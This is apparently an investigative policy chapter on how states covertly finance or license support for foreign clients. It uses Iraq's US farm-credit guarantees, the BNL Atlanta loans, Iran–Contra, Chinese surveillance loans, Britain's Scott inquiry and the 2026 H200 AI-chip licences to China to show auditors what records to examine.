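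The government can use new credit to postpone the problem of repaying its debts. Suppose it borrows $500 million every year and repays each loan in three equal yearly instalments. Ignoring interest, this adds $500 million to its cash in the first year, $333 million in the second, $167 million in the third and nothing from the fourth year on. By then it has received a net $1 billion, all of which it still owes. If the lending stops, it must repay $500 million in the next year without new credit, and would be tempted to default. If it did, the guarantor would owe the banks $980 million.

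Credit frees cash in this way only if the client would have bought the grain anyway. Iraq was importing more than three-quarters of its food by 1990. When its American guarantees ran out that year, it bought from Argentina, Australia, Saudi Arabia and others, partly on credit and partly for cash. This is fairly good evidence that the guarantees had been saving it money. But in 1988, when grain prices had risen, the Agriculture Department argued that Iraq could not keep up its imports without more credit. To the extent that this was true, the credit bought food that Iraqis would otherwise have gone without. Nobody has established how much of the credit freed cash and how much paid for additional food.

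### The credit objections over Iraq

Iraq joined the scheme in fiscal year 1983, in the middle of its war with Iran, when Washington was looking for ways to help it. American farm exports to Iraq had been below $135 million the year before. GAO gives these figures for the guarantees that followed:

| Fiscal year | Guarantees approved for Iraq ($ million) | Iraq's share of all such guarantees |
|---|---|---|
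| 1983 | 401.9 | 8% |
| 1984 | 513.3 | 15% |
| 1985 | 340.1 | 14% |
| 1986 | 392.9 | 15% |
| 1987 | 652.5 | 23% |
| 1988 | 1,113.2 | 25% |
| 1989 | 1,088.8 | 21% |
| 1990 | 481.2 | 11% |
| Total | 4,983.9 | 17% |

The Agriculture Department made the decisions, but first it had to consult the National Advisory Council on International Monetary and Financial Policies, an interagency committee that included the Treasury, the State Department, the Federal Reserve and the Export-Import Bank. One member formally opposed lending to Iraq as early as January 1985. In August 1988 two members said $600 million was a reasonable limit for the coming year, but the majority backed Agriculture, which approved $1.05 billion. In April 1989 one member found that Iraq was repaying only those creditors that lent it larger amounts of new money. By August 1989 only the United States and Britain still offered Iraq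 farm credit.

In its own risk papers, the Agriculture Department rated Iraq a high-risk market and noted that Iraq was in effect making repayment conditional on further guarantees. Officials feared that if they cut the programme, Iraq would stop paying what it already owed. The lender is in the same position in the fourth year of the example.

The clearest case of officials overruling advice came in September 1988. Congress was considering sanctions on Iraq for using chemical weapons against its Kurdish population, and Agriculture wanted to move $36.5 million of other countries' credit to Iraq. Eight senior staff warned the corporation's general sales manager in writing that Iraq would probably stop paying if the sanctions passed, but the manager approved the money. Agriculture said that Iraq was up to date with its payments and needed the credit, and that the State Department's official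 position was that no evidence linked the Iraqi government to the gassing. Nine days before the staff's memo, a senior State Department official had written to the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Iraq had used chemical weapons against the Kurds.

Officials are entitled to overrule credit advice, and they had a reasonable case for doing so, since farmers had surpluses to sell and Iraq had oil. The government was open about the guarantees, some of which it announced in press releases, but it concealed the disagreement over them. According to GAO's *Agricultural Loan Guarantees* (1993), the council's approval letters left out dissenting views, so Agriculture could give the impression that the agencies were unanimous. Agriculture also described the council as a financial review, although the members chiefly responsible for financial matters were in the minority.

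Iraq stopped paying after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, leaving about $2 billion of the Commodity Credit Corporation's guarantees at risk. Mendelowitz (1991) testified for GAO to a House subcommittee, in *Iraq's Participation in the Commodity Credit Corporation's GSM-102/103 Export Credit Guarantee Programs*, that foreign policy and farm trade had driven the programme. By then Congress had passed a farm law forbidding the use of these guarantees for foreign policy purposes.

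### BNL's Atlanta branch

BNL was one of the banks that bought guaranteed Iraqi debt. Its headquarters in Rome had limited the Atlanta branch to $100 million in farm loans to Iraq, plus $50 million, fully secured, to Iraq's central bank. The branch far exceeded these limits. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report *The Intelligence Community's Involvement in the Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL) Affair* (1993) traces the start to 1985, when the branch took over a $13 million unsecured Iraqi loan. It then financed $556 million of guaranteed purchases for fiscal year 1986, $619 million for 1987 and $665 million for 1988.

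In 1988 Iraq switched from using the branch for guaranteed farm credit to using it to finance industrial goods. Between February 1988 and April 1989, the branch's manager, Christopher Drogoul, and his staff signed four loan agreements, worth about $2.16 billion in all, with Iraq's central bank and its Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization, which ran both weapons and civilian factories. With the farm loans, the total came to more than $4 billion, and the American government alleged that Rome had authorised none of the excess.

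*BNL*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security in 2003 as part of Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, explains how the industrial money reached suppliers. About $800 million went out through some 2,500 letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay exporters who present specified papers, such as proof of shipment. The branch paid a similar sum "off-book" into Iraqi accounts in the United States, from which Iraq could send it anywhere, and falsified records to hide the loans from its head office in Rome and the regulators. The paperwork could be as little as a fax to Drogoul from an Iraqi-owned company in London, listing firms and the amounts Iraq owed them. Exporters did not always know where their money came from.

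Published figures for the guaranteed part of the lending vary widely. The Senate staff report gives $1.6 billion in its account of Drogoul's guilty plea and almost $1.9 billion elsewhere. Mendelowitz also gave about $1.9 billion, but said that Iraq owed BNL only about $347 million on these loans when it invaded Kuwait. GAO's 1990 report gives $750 million, and the institute gives about $900 million. Some of the difference may come from counting the loans at different times, since Iraq repaid some as it took out others. Anyone who uses such a figure should check whether it is the total lent or the balance owed on a particular day.

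Two employees reported the loans to federal authorities in July 1989, and the FBI raided the branch on 4 August. Most of the industrial money had gone by then. Prosecutors in Atlanta treated the bank's headquarters in Rome as the victim of a fraud, but officials at the Justice Department in Washington doubted that it was. All the Atlanta employees whom prosecutors charged eventually pleaded guilty to some of the counts. The court concluded that they had gone to extraordinary lengths to hide the lending, but that headquarters knew, should have known or could have known with minimal diligence. Judges and investigators disagreed about how much American officials knew, though staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no evidence that the CIA knew of the illegal lending before the raid.

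State ownership therefore does not by itself prove that the Italian government approved the loans. BNL's government backing let the branch borrow cheaply, so Italian public credit helped to pay for Iraqi procurement whether or not anyone in Rome had decided that it should. Events after the raid are better evidence of intent, because headquarters could no longer claim ignorance of the loans. BNL at first stopped honouring many of the letters of credit, and Iraq threatened to withhold interest. In January 1990, after months of secret negotiations, the bank agreed to let Iraq use its remaining credit. BNL was worried about its profits, and the Italian government about its other business with Iraq. In November 1989, during those negotiations, the American administration had approved $1 billion of new farm guarantees in two halves, and it did not withhold the second half until May 1990.

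### The Iran–Contra "Enterprise"

The Atlanta scheme depended on a bank and, for its farm loans, on a guarantee that Congress had authorised. In the Iran–Contra affair, American officials raised money that Congress had not provided. From October 1984 to October 1986, the Boland Amendment barred American help for the military activities of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but National Security Council staff supplied them anyway.

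Lawrence Walsh, the court-appointed independent counsel, found that the money for the Nicaraguan Contras came from foreign governments, wealthy Americans and the profits of secret arms sales to Iran. Oliver North, a member of the National Security Council staff, controlled it through the "Enterprise", a network of companies and Swiss bank accounts that he ran with Richard Secord, a retired general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman. More than $47 million passed through its accounts. The Enterprise made its arms profits by charging Iran more than it had paid the US government for the weapons.

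The congressional committees that investigated in 1987 put the profit on the Iranian sales at about $16 million, of which less than $4 million reached the contras. Saudi Arabia was the largest foreign donor, with about $32 million, but most of that went directly to an account that a contra leader controlled, so it is not part of the $47 million. Brunei sent $10 million to a stranger's Swiss account because two digits in the account number were transposed. An investigator who looked only at the Enterprise's books would have missed most of the foreign money.

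Outside events exposed the scheme before any audit did. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane, and the surviving crew member said he worked for the CIA. A Lebanese publication reported the arms sales to Iran a month later. Justice Department officials then discovered that money from Iran had gone to the contras. Hakim gave the congressional committees the Enterprise's financial records in return for immunity, and the Swiss authorities later released bank records to Walsh. The financial and bank records were especially valuable because officials had destroyed some of the government's papers.

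Prosecutors also had more success with ordinary financial charges than with the main conspiracy count against North, which ended because the government refused to declassify evidence. Two fundraisers pleaded guilty to misusing a tax-exempt foundation, and a jury convicted Thomas Clines, an associate of Secord, of failing to report his income from the Enterprise. Lake Resources, the company Hakim used to launder the money, pleaded guilty to stealing government property by diverting the proceeds of the arms sales. An aide looking into a similar arrangement would benefit from involving tax and charity investigators early, since they can often prove their cases without classified evidence.

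In 1991, Congress tightened the law to require that covert action findings disclose outside funders. A third country could easily fund covert AI support, for instance by paying a cloud company for computing power that an armed group or friendly government uses. The payment would not appear in American accounts, but the cloud company's invoices would still name whoever paid.

### Chinese loans for surveillance systems

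A state bank can also lend a client the money to buy a finished system, on condition that companies from the lending state build it. The bank can pay these contractors directly, so much of the money may never reach the client. The debt should appear in the client's public accounts, though perhaps only under a heading such as public safety.

In 2011, Chinese companies, including the state-controlled exporter CEIEC and Huawei, began building ECU-911, Ecuador's national network for emergency calls and video monitoring. The New York Times article *Made in China, Exported to the World* (Mozur, Kessel and Chan, 2019) reported that the network had 4,300 cameras, that Ecuador had paid for it with Chinese loans and supplied oil in return, and that the footage went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of pursuing the government's opponents. Its managers presented it as a service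 for emergencies and fighting crime. People in 16 centres did most of the monitoring, so it was not yet much of an AI system. But once a country has cameras and control rooms, adding facial recognition software probably costs far less than the original loan and may appear in the accounts as maintenance.

The terms of state loans are often secret. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn, Morris and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 countries. Every contract with the China Development Bank contained a confidentiality clause, as did 43 per cent of those with the Export-Import Bank of China and every contract in the sample from 2014 onwards. These clauses generally forbid the borrower to reveal the terms, and in some cases even the existence of the loan, whereas confidentiality clauses in ordinary commercial lending mostly bind the lender.

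Banks have legitimate reasons to keep prices from competitors, but a confidentiality clause becomes a means of covert support if the borrower's ministers use it to hide the debt from a parliament or audit office with a legal right to know. Some clauses allow disclosure that the law requires, so an auditor who is refused should ask to see the exact wording. About three in ten of the contracts also required the borrower to keep a special bank account as security, often with export earnings in it. Such an account may appear in the books of a central bank or state oil company even if the finance ministry will not discuss the loan. The ECU-911 loan's own contract would show whether it had either kind of clause.

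### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also openly uses public finance to spread AI. Executive Order 14320 directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems, and U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) asked for public comment before inviting proposals. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications from 1 April to 30 June. Each proposal had to describe the group, the target markets, any federal support it wanted and how the deal would serve the national interest. The State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office were to help evaluate them as appropriate.

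The U.S. Department of Commerce received 78 applications to its American AI Exports program and said that support for the winners might include access to federal financing and faster review of export licences (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports*, 2026). It chose 33 groups in November, after renaming the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". A published list names 19 companies as leaders of the groups, and selection brings government support but no export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Salesforce is among the companies chosen (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

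Because the criteria and the list of leading companies are public, the programme as a whole is not covert support. Individual deals may be harder to see, since licence files remain confidential and the published list does not show what finance each buyer receives. The second route into the programme, which Commerce scheduled to open on 30 November, therefore deserves more attention. It is for groups that form around one overseas deal and need supply only the parts that deal requires, possibly little more than chips. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article about the announcement on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that these groups also get priority for licences and federal financing. A committee could ask for each proposal's request for federal support and the agencies' written evaluations.

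*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If the foreign buyer would have paid cash, federal credit also frees up its money for other purposes, as guarantees on grain sales may have done for Iraq. The 1990 prohibition covers farm guarantees, so it would not stop officials from using AI finance for foreign policy. Foreign policy is one of the programme's stated aims, so its credit staff may face the same pressure that Agriculture Department staff did.

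The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which offers loans and guarantees, could be a source of finance. GAO (2026) examined the bank's defences against fraud and found that it was not collecting information that would help it act early. GAO also checked transactions from January 2022 to June 2025 and found no party that the government had banned from federal assistance. This is mildly reassuring, but a front company may never have been on a list of banned parties.

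### What an auditor looks for

**Loans missing from the books.** Auditors cannot find an off-book loan in the lender's ledger, but they can ask the borrower to confirm in writing what it owes and compare the answer with the lender's figure. Iraq insisted after the raid that its agreements with BNL were legal, so it might well have confirmed them to an auditor who asked. Exporters' bank statements may also show that someone other than the buyer paid. Weak approvals and unusually generous terms are other warning signs. Only one Atlanta official signed the last Iraqi agreement, for $1.155 billion, although BNL's rules required more signatures. According to a May 1989 internal memo at Matrix Churchill Corporation, an Iraqi-controlled company in Ohio, two large American banks had balked at terms like BNL's. In some cases BNL lent Iraq's central bank the collateral for credit from other banks,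 which made Iraq look more creditworthy than it was.

To find out whether officials overruled advice against a credit, an auditor needs the record of how each agency voted, not just the final approval letter. The advisory council recorded each member's vote on a poll sheet, and similar records probably exist wherever agencies vote on credit. When the State and Treasury departments refused GAO the council's minutes in 1990, its auditors reconstructed the debate from interviews and informal notes. GAO later recommended that the Treasury pass on the full range of members' concerns. GAO's website marks that recommendation as implemented but describes the Treasury's answer as apparently "a nonresponse", so the label alone doesn't show that the problem was fixed. Disagreement among agencies is normal and proves nothing by itself. It is more serious if someone removed it from the papers that went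 to ministers or legislators, or if the official reason for overruling it contradicts what the government was saying elsewhere at the time.

**Goods that do not match the stated purpose.** Iraq asked exporters under the farm programme for free "after sales services", which included truck parts, tyres and air conditioners, some with possible military uses. The Department of Agriculture told Iraq in September 1988 that this was unacceptable, but the requests continued until April 1990. The department also found a pattern of unusually high prices in 1985–1987. High prices can hide extras. If an exporter invoices $100 million of wheat at $115 million, the guarantee covers 98 per cent of the larger sum, and the exporter has $15 million to spend on other things the buyer wants.

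The Agriculture Department's review covered only a limited set of transactions and found no evidence that Iraq had diverted the food. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), an official complained before the review's release that it gave a "rosy" picture and left out bribes and possible trades of food for arms. The department published the review essentially unchanged and stood by its finding.

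The industrial loans showed a plainer mismatch between declared purpose and customer. BNL financed a glass-fibre plant that Iraq had declared to be civilian, but the customer, the Iraqi state body TECHCORP, had links to the ballistic missile programme. After BNL stopped paying, Iraq's military industry organisation provided the money owed to Matrix Churchill, which was managing the construction. A secret TECHCORP letter about that settlement showed that TECHCORP itself was part of a military programme. Auditors of AI loans can likewise compare the declared purpose with the equipment and with whoever pays when the original finance fails. A loan for traffic cameras, for example, should not be paying for thousands of chips designed to train large models.

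## Reading export licences: machine tools for Iraq and AI chips for China

Export licence records show which exports officials approved, to whom and for what stated use. They are most useful to an inquiry when compared with the government's public statements at the time, because ministers can change a policy in practice without changing its published wording. British ministers did this with defence sales to Iraq after 1988.

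### The order in which to read the records

It is easiest to start with the policy and work towards the delivery.

| Stage | Records to obtain | Sign of a gap between declared and actual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Declared policy | Published rules, ministers' statements and answers to legislators | Officials grant licences that the published criteria would exclude |
| Internal guidelines | Minutes, ministers' letters, instructions to licensing staff | A new wording or "interpretation" that nobody announced |
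| Application | The form, and notes of contacts between officials and the applicant | Officials suggested how to describe the goods |
| End user | The buyer's declaration, ownership records, intelligence reports | Another agency regards the buyer as military, or its office is empty |
| Approval | The licence, its conditions and each agency's recommendation | Officials overruled objections or never checked the conditions |
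| Delivery | Shipping, customs and test records, the supplier's accounts | Quantities or addresses differ from the licence |

Licensing officials have discretion, so one odd licence is little proof of covert support. A run of licences that the declared policy would have ruled out is much better evidence, especially if officials had been warned about the buyer. It therefore helps to put the dates of the warnings, the licence approvals and ministers' public statements about the policy on a single timeline.

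### Britain's guidelines and their relaxation

When Iran and Iraq went to war in 1980, Britain banned the sale of lethal weapons to both. In 1984 it also began to control some non-lethal goods, according to the government's own account, *Government Policy on the Control of Exports to Iran and Iraq 1980-1990* (1996). Ministers adopted guidelines for these goods at the end of that year, and the foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, announced them to Parliament in October 1985. The guidelines kept the ban on lethal equipment and committed the government to refuse new orders for any defence equipment that would significantly increase either side's ability to prolong or worsen the war. Ministers decided what counted as significant, which already gave them some discretion.

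Iran and Iraq stopped fighting in August 1988. That December three junior ministers, William Waldegrave at the Foreign Office, Alan Clark at Trade and Lord Trefgarne at Defence, agreed new wording under which they would refuse only equipment that would directly and significantly help either country to mount an offensive in breach of the ceasefire. Ministers had good reason under the old wording to refuse a lathe suited to making shells, but they could now license it if they thought Iraq was only restocking. After Iran's leader called for the death of the novelist Salman Rushdie in February 1989, ministers returned to stricter treatment of Iran but kept the relaxed approach to Iraq, so a policy the government had presented as even-handed now favoured Iraq.

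Ministers did not announce any of this. The official inquiry found that they wanted to avoid a public outcry, according to the Irish Times' *The main Scott findings at a glance*. Iraq had gassed its Kurdish population that year, and an official in Howe's office had written that relaxing restrictions on arms sales so soon after condemning the gassing could look cynical.

### The machine tools

Matrix Churchill, which Iraqi interests had bought in 1987, made computer-controlled lathes in Coventry. It was the British counterpart of the Ohio company that dealt with BNL. Its lathes could make car parts or shell cases, so the export licence depended on what the buyer intended to do with them.

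The company's applications presented the work as general engineering. As a minister, Clark had encouraged this at a meeting in January 1988, where he advised machine-tool makers worried about their Iraqi orders to stress the peaceful uses of their machines. At the trial of three Matrix Churchill directors in 1992, he conceded that he had been economical with the truth, because he had known that the Iraqis would also make munitions. An investigator who read only the forms would have blamed the company alone for the incomplete description.

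British intelligence had reported by late 1987 that Iraqi munitions factories were buying machine tools from British firms. Ministers still let orders proceed in 1988 and approved more in late 1989, but the reports did not reach everyone involved in the decisions. HM Treasury's *Scott Clears Waldegrave of Intent to Mislead* (1996), issued when Waldegrave was a Treasury minister, reports him as saying that, according to the Scott inquiry's findings, he would have stopped the machine tool exports if certain intelligence reports had reached him. An intelligence report's distribution list is therefore worth obtaining along with its text, because a department may have known something that the minister signing for it did not.

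Customs officers, who had not taken part in these decisions, prosecuted the directors over the exports. The case collapsed in November 1992 after the judge ordered the release of government papers that ministers had tried to withhold. The prime minister, John Major, then commissioned an inquiry under a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott.

### What the Scott Report found about Parliament

On the day the report was published, the trade secretary, Ian Lang, told the House of Commons that Scott had taken evidence from 268 witnesses and received tens of thousands of pages from government files (Hansard, 1996). During 1989, members of Parliament had asked whether the policy on Iraq had changed, and Waldegrave had signed letters telling them that it had not. Scott concluded that the policy had changed, and wrote that calling the new wording an interpretation of the old one was "so plainly inapposite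 as to be incapable of being sustained by serious argument". He also found that the government had deliberately failed to tell Parliament the current state of its policy on non-lethal arms sales to Iraq.

Ministers disputed the first finding, on which the rest depended. They argued that the guidelines had always been flexible and that the ceasefire was one of the changing circumstances they had to take into account. According to a statement in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the interpretation had evolved but the guidelines had not, so the question of deliberately misleading the House did not arise. As evidence of restraint, the statement cites ministers' outright rejection of the sale of Hawk trainer aircraft and the great care officials took over borderline cases. Three weeks after the report was published, according to Hansard for 8 March 1996, a Foreign Office minister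 still maintained that the Howe guidelines "were not changed". He was answering a question about six members who, according to the questioner, had received answers that Scott found inadequate and misleading.

Ministers did more than decide individual cases generously, which weakens the flexibility argument. They had agreed a replacement text and, in 1989, applied different standards to Iran and Iraq. The academic study *Hutton and Scott* goes further than the judge's criticism of the parliamentary answers. It interprets his report as proof that the government manipulated its guidelines so that Iraq got most of what its military needed while Iran did not. This interpretation describes the policy's effect and leaves open whether ministers planned it from the start.

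The government also stressed that Scott had found no plot to arm Saddam Hussein and no exports of lethal weapons. Both points appear right on the evidence he published. But the 1985 guidelines also covered non-lethal defence equipment, and ministers had misinformed Parliament about that part of the policy.

Scott distinguished between keeping quiet and lying, and accepted that Waldegrave "did not intend his letters to be misleading and did not so regard them". In the Commons debate on 26 February 1996 (Hansard), the opposition MP John Reid cited other passages of the report, asking whether Waldegrave could honourably stay in the cabinet when Scott had written that Parliament was misled "deliberately" and "designedly". These findings are compatible if Waldegrave chose not to reveal the new wording and had persuaded himself that it was not a new policy. The case then meets the test of deliberate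 concealment without a finding that anyone knowingly lied. An inquiry that tries to prove lying may fail where one that asks who decided not to tell Parliament, and why, would succeed.

Parliament's claim to accurate answers rested mainly on the convention that ministers account to it, and no statute required ministers to announce a change in the guidelines. If legal entitlement is the only test, the British case is therefore weaker than a breach of the American reporting laws, although the concealment is better documented than in most such cases.

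### American licences for Iraq

The United States also professed neutrality in the Iran–Iraq war. It had removed Iraq from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1982, which made it easier to license dual-use goods for export there. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in October 1992, the chairman, Donald Riegle, said that the executive branch had approved 771 licences for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. The licences were worth about $1.5 billion, but according to the Commerce Department only about $500 million worth of goods had shipped.

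The 771 licences include those for civilian buyers, so the number is an upper limit on licences for military users. The buyers' names are more informative than the total. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, testified to Congress that approved buyers included Saad 16, a missile research centre near Mosul, and the Nassr State Enterprise, which also worked on missiles. Because the files named these institutions, investigators did not have to uncover a front company. They had to establish what licensing officials knew about each institution and whether the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies had informed those officials.

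Other files listed recipients that sounded harmless. Riegle's staff reported in 1994 that the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of biological samples, had sent anthrax cultures to Iraq's Ministry of Higher Education in 1986 and to its Ministry of Trade in 1988, under Commerce licences. Laboratories use such cultures for legitimate medical research, but naming a ministry as the recipient doesn't show who will use them, because the ministry can pass them to any laboratory it controls. Iraq later admitted to UN inspectors that it had made anthrax weapons.

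The argument that the US government concealed its support depends partly on Commerce Department officials having altered the descriptions on some licences before giving them to Congress. The licensing itself was confidential, as usual. Washington had never published a rule against selling dual-use goods to Iraqi state bodies, so licensing such a sale did not necessarily contradict its declared policy, whereas Matrix Churchill's licences did contradict Britain's.

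### The announced policy on H200 chips

The American policy on AI chips for China was public from the start. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but no longer leading AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the revised policy on 13 January, and the rule took effect two days later.

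According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications for the H200, its AMD equivalent the MI325X, and weaker chips would no longer face a presumption of denial. BIS would judge them case by case if the applicant supplied certain assurances. Among other things, the applicant had to:

- confirm that the chips were not for a military or military-intelligence user, including one with remote access;
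- describe how the buyer would screen its own customers, and list any remote users in China and seven other countries;
- show that the sale would not delay American customers' orders, and that China's total would not exceed half of what American customers had received of the same chip;
- have an independent laboratory in the United States test a sample of every shipment.

An auditor can check compliance with these conditions. Under the 50 per cent limit, all of the roughly 880,000 chips BIS had approved by May could ship only if American customers had received about 1.76 million chips of the same models. Applicants had to report their American shipments, so the figures should be in the file. Any approval dated between Trump's announcement and 15 January would also need an explanation, because the published rule still presumed denial then.

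Unannounced decisions can change who qualifies under a published rule. The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign firms that exporters need a licence to ship to. If officials stop adding names, more buyers remain eligible without any change to the rule's text. Shepardson and Freifeld recalled in a Reuters report of 14 July 2026 that, according to two people familiar with the matter, Commerce had sought to avoid raising tensions with Beijing by holding off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Gregory Meeks complained that Commerce had listed no Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS replied that it was important to enforce the existing list.

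The halt in new listings resembles the British relaxation more closely than the chip sales do. Anyone could see that new listings had stopped, but only internal papers would show whether somebody ordered it, and why. Anonymous sources are not enough to establish that.

### What the November 2026 records contain

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records on 19 November 2026, and its chairman, Brian Mast, called them the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The records cover December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell about 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 per cent.

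The two numbers are easy to confuse. Dhar's New York Times report *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, reprinted in the Business Times of Singapore, correctly gives the number approved as more than 800,000, but the subheading wrongly says that Commerce approved more than 3.4 million.

The 26 per cent is not an approval rate in the usual sense, because the remaining 74 per cent includes applications BIS had not yet decided. For comparison, Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) reports that officials decided 242 applications in the first quarter of 2022, approving 192, denying 19 and returning 31 without action. That is an approval rate of 79 per cent, or 91 per cent excluding the returned applications. A meaningful rate for the AI chips would need the same breakdown. BIS also approved more buyers after the tally closed,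 including a unit of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of law that requires it.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals | When the Pentagon listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | June 2026 |
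| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | June 2026 |
| Total | 272,000 | 30.9% | |

Almost a third of the approved chips were for these four companies, a share the former US official Chris McGuire called "astonishing" (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). The dates weaken that criticism. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from a conservative site generally critical of the sales, points out that only Tencent was on the list when BIS granted these licences. Tencent's share of the approved chips was 17 per cent. Whether the criticism holds for the other three companies depends on what the Pentagon had told Commerce before June. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reports that the Pentagon published a version of the list in February and withdrew it within minutes, without explanation. A committee could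 ask for that version. If it named the three companies, officials would have approved the chips knowing, or easily able to find out, how the Pentagon regarded them.

The January rule tests whether a company is a "military end user" under export law, and being on the Pentagon's list does not make it one. According to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms allegedly aiding Chinese military* (Avcıoğlu, 2026), listing imposes no broad sanctions, though it can restrict Pentagon contracts and research funding. Mint reports that the Pentagon based the June listings on the companies' affiliation with China's industry ministry, which does not require a direct relationship with the armed forces. BIS could therefore have approved Tencent's chips without breaking its own rule, but it would still have to explain to Congress why the Pentagon's finding did not matter. Commerce's defence that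 several agencies take part in licensing decisions also gives Congress reason to ask what the Pentagon recommended on each Tencent application.

### The suspected front companies

Buyers often hire another firm to install chips in a data centre, and that firm handles the goods. The committee drew attention to three companies that many of Nvidia's applications named as possible installers: Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. New York Times reporters had visited the Chinese offices of Maginfra and New Matrix, found them empty and met nobody there who had heard of either company. Mast called both "fake companies". The reporters also wrote that Aivres was a subsidiary of a Chinese company under American sanctions.

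An empty office is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that a company is a front. The firms' precise role also matters. Dhar says Commerce approved sales to them, but Mast spoke only of his concern "if" Commerce had granted approvals, and a possible installer is not necessarily a buyer. The licences should settle this. The newspaper's reports appeared in September and October 2026, months after the approvals, so they cannot show what BIS knew in the spring. They do show that an ordinary visit would have raised doubts.

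In April Nvidia had also applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company with ties to Megaspeed, an intermediary under criminal investigation over possible chip smuggling. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the company "did not and will not" ship an H200 to it, and that all Nvidia's shipments were legal and authorised. AMD said it complied with American law and had a rigorous process for ensuring this.

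Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. Some of those ratings were probably reasonable, since Tencent and Alibaba run large data centres of their own. But the applications gave the same rating for an internet giant, a firm with an empty office and a company linked to a smuggling investigation, so the ratings cannot have helped officials tell them apart. It would be useful to know whether BIS staff ever challenged a rating or asked for the evidence behind it.

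### Why approvals are not deliveries

A licence permits a sale but does not require it. When the same House committee published licences for sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in 2021, Commerce replied that only about half of all licences are used (Reuters' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*). Licences generally last four years, so an exporter may use one long after the political debate has shifted.

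The Chinese government also held back H200 sales, approving few purchases because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce enforcement official, David Peters, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese firms had clearance to buy but had received nothing. On 14 July, Kessler testified that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". By then BIS had approved nearly 880,000 H200s and MI325Xs, so treating approvals as shipments would have greatly overestimated exports.

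The figures for later months are harder to reconcile. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) warns that not all of this revenue came from H200s. It also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of those, each chip would have sold for $4,000, far too little for an H200. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the Hong Kong figure is wrong. In either case, Kessler's "minimal" may have been accurate in July and out of date by autumn. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without giving a reason.

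The sales conditions produce records that are better evidence of deliveries than any of these statements. Manufacturers assemble the chips in Taiwan, but under Trump's terms every batch bound for China must first enter the United States, where it incurs a 25 per cent tariff. Customs should therefore have a record of each batch. The exporter must also send BIS a laboratory certificate before each shipment leaves. A committee could count the certificates, compare them with the tariff receipts and ask Nvidia to explain any difference. It could also ask whether BIS has cancelled the unused licences, since Nvidia could otherwise resume shipments without a new government decision.

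### What was hidden, and from whom

The administration was open about its decision to allow H200 sales to China, the conditions it set and the fact that it was granting licences. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren were able to challenge the policy within weeks. Their letter, which Meeks's office published, demanded the licensing information by 12 January 2026 and a briefing before BIS approved any H200 licence. By May, Reuters had named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as approved buyers.

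Until November, the public could not see how many chips each company had applied for, which intermediaries the applications named or how the applicants had rated the risk of diversion. Commerce was following the confidentiality rule in the Export Control Reform Act, and Kessler testified in July that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. On that evidence, this was confidential licensing under an announced policy rather than covert support.

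That judgement would change if the list had left out the intermediaries, or if BIS had known that Maginfra or New Matrix was a shell and approved the licences anyway. Neither has been established. Mast's committee plans to question Howard Lutnick and Kessler in December 2026 and can compare the list Congress received before July with the full files.

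## Tolerated diversion through third countries

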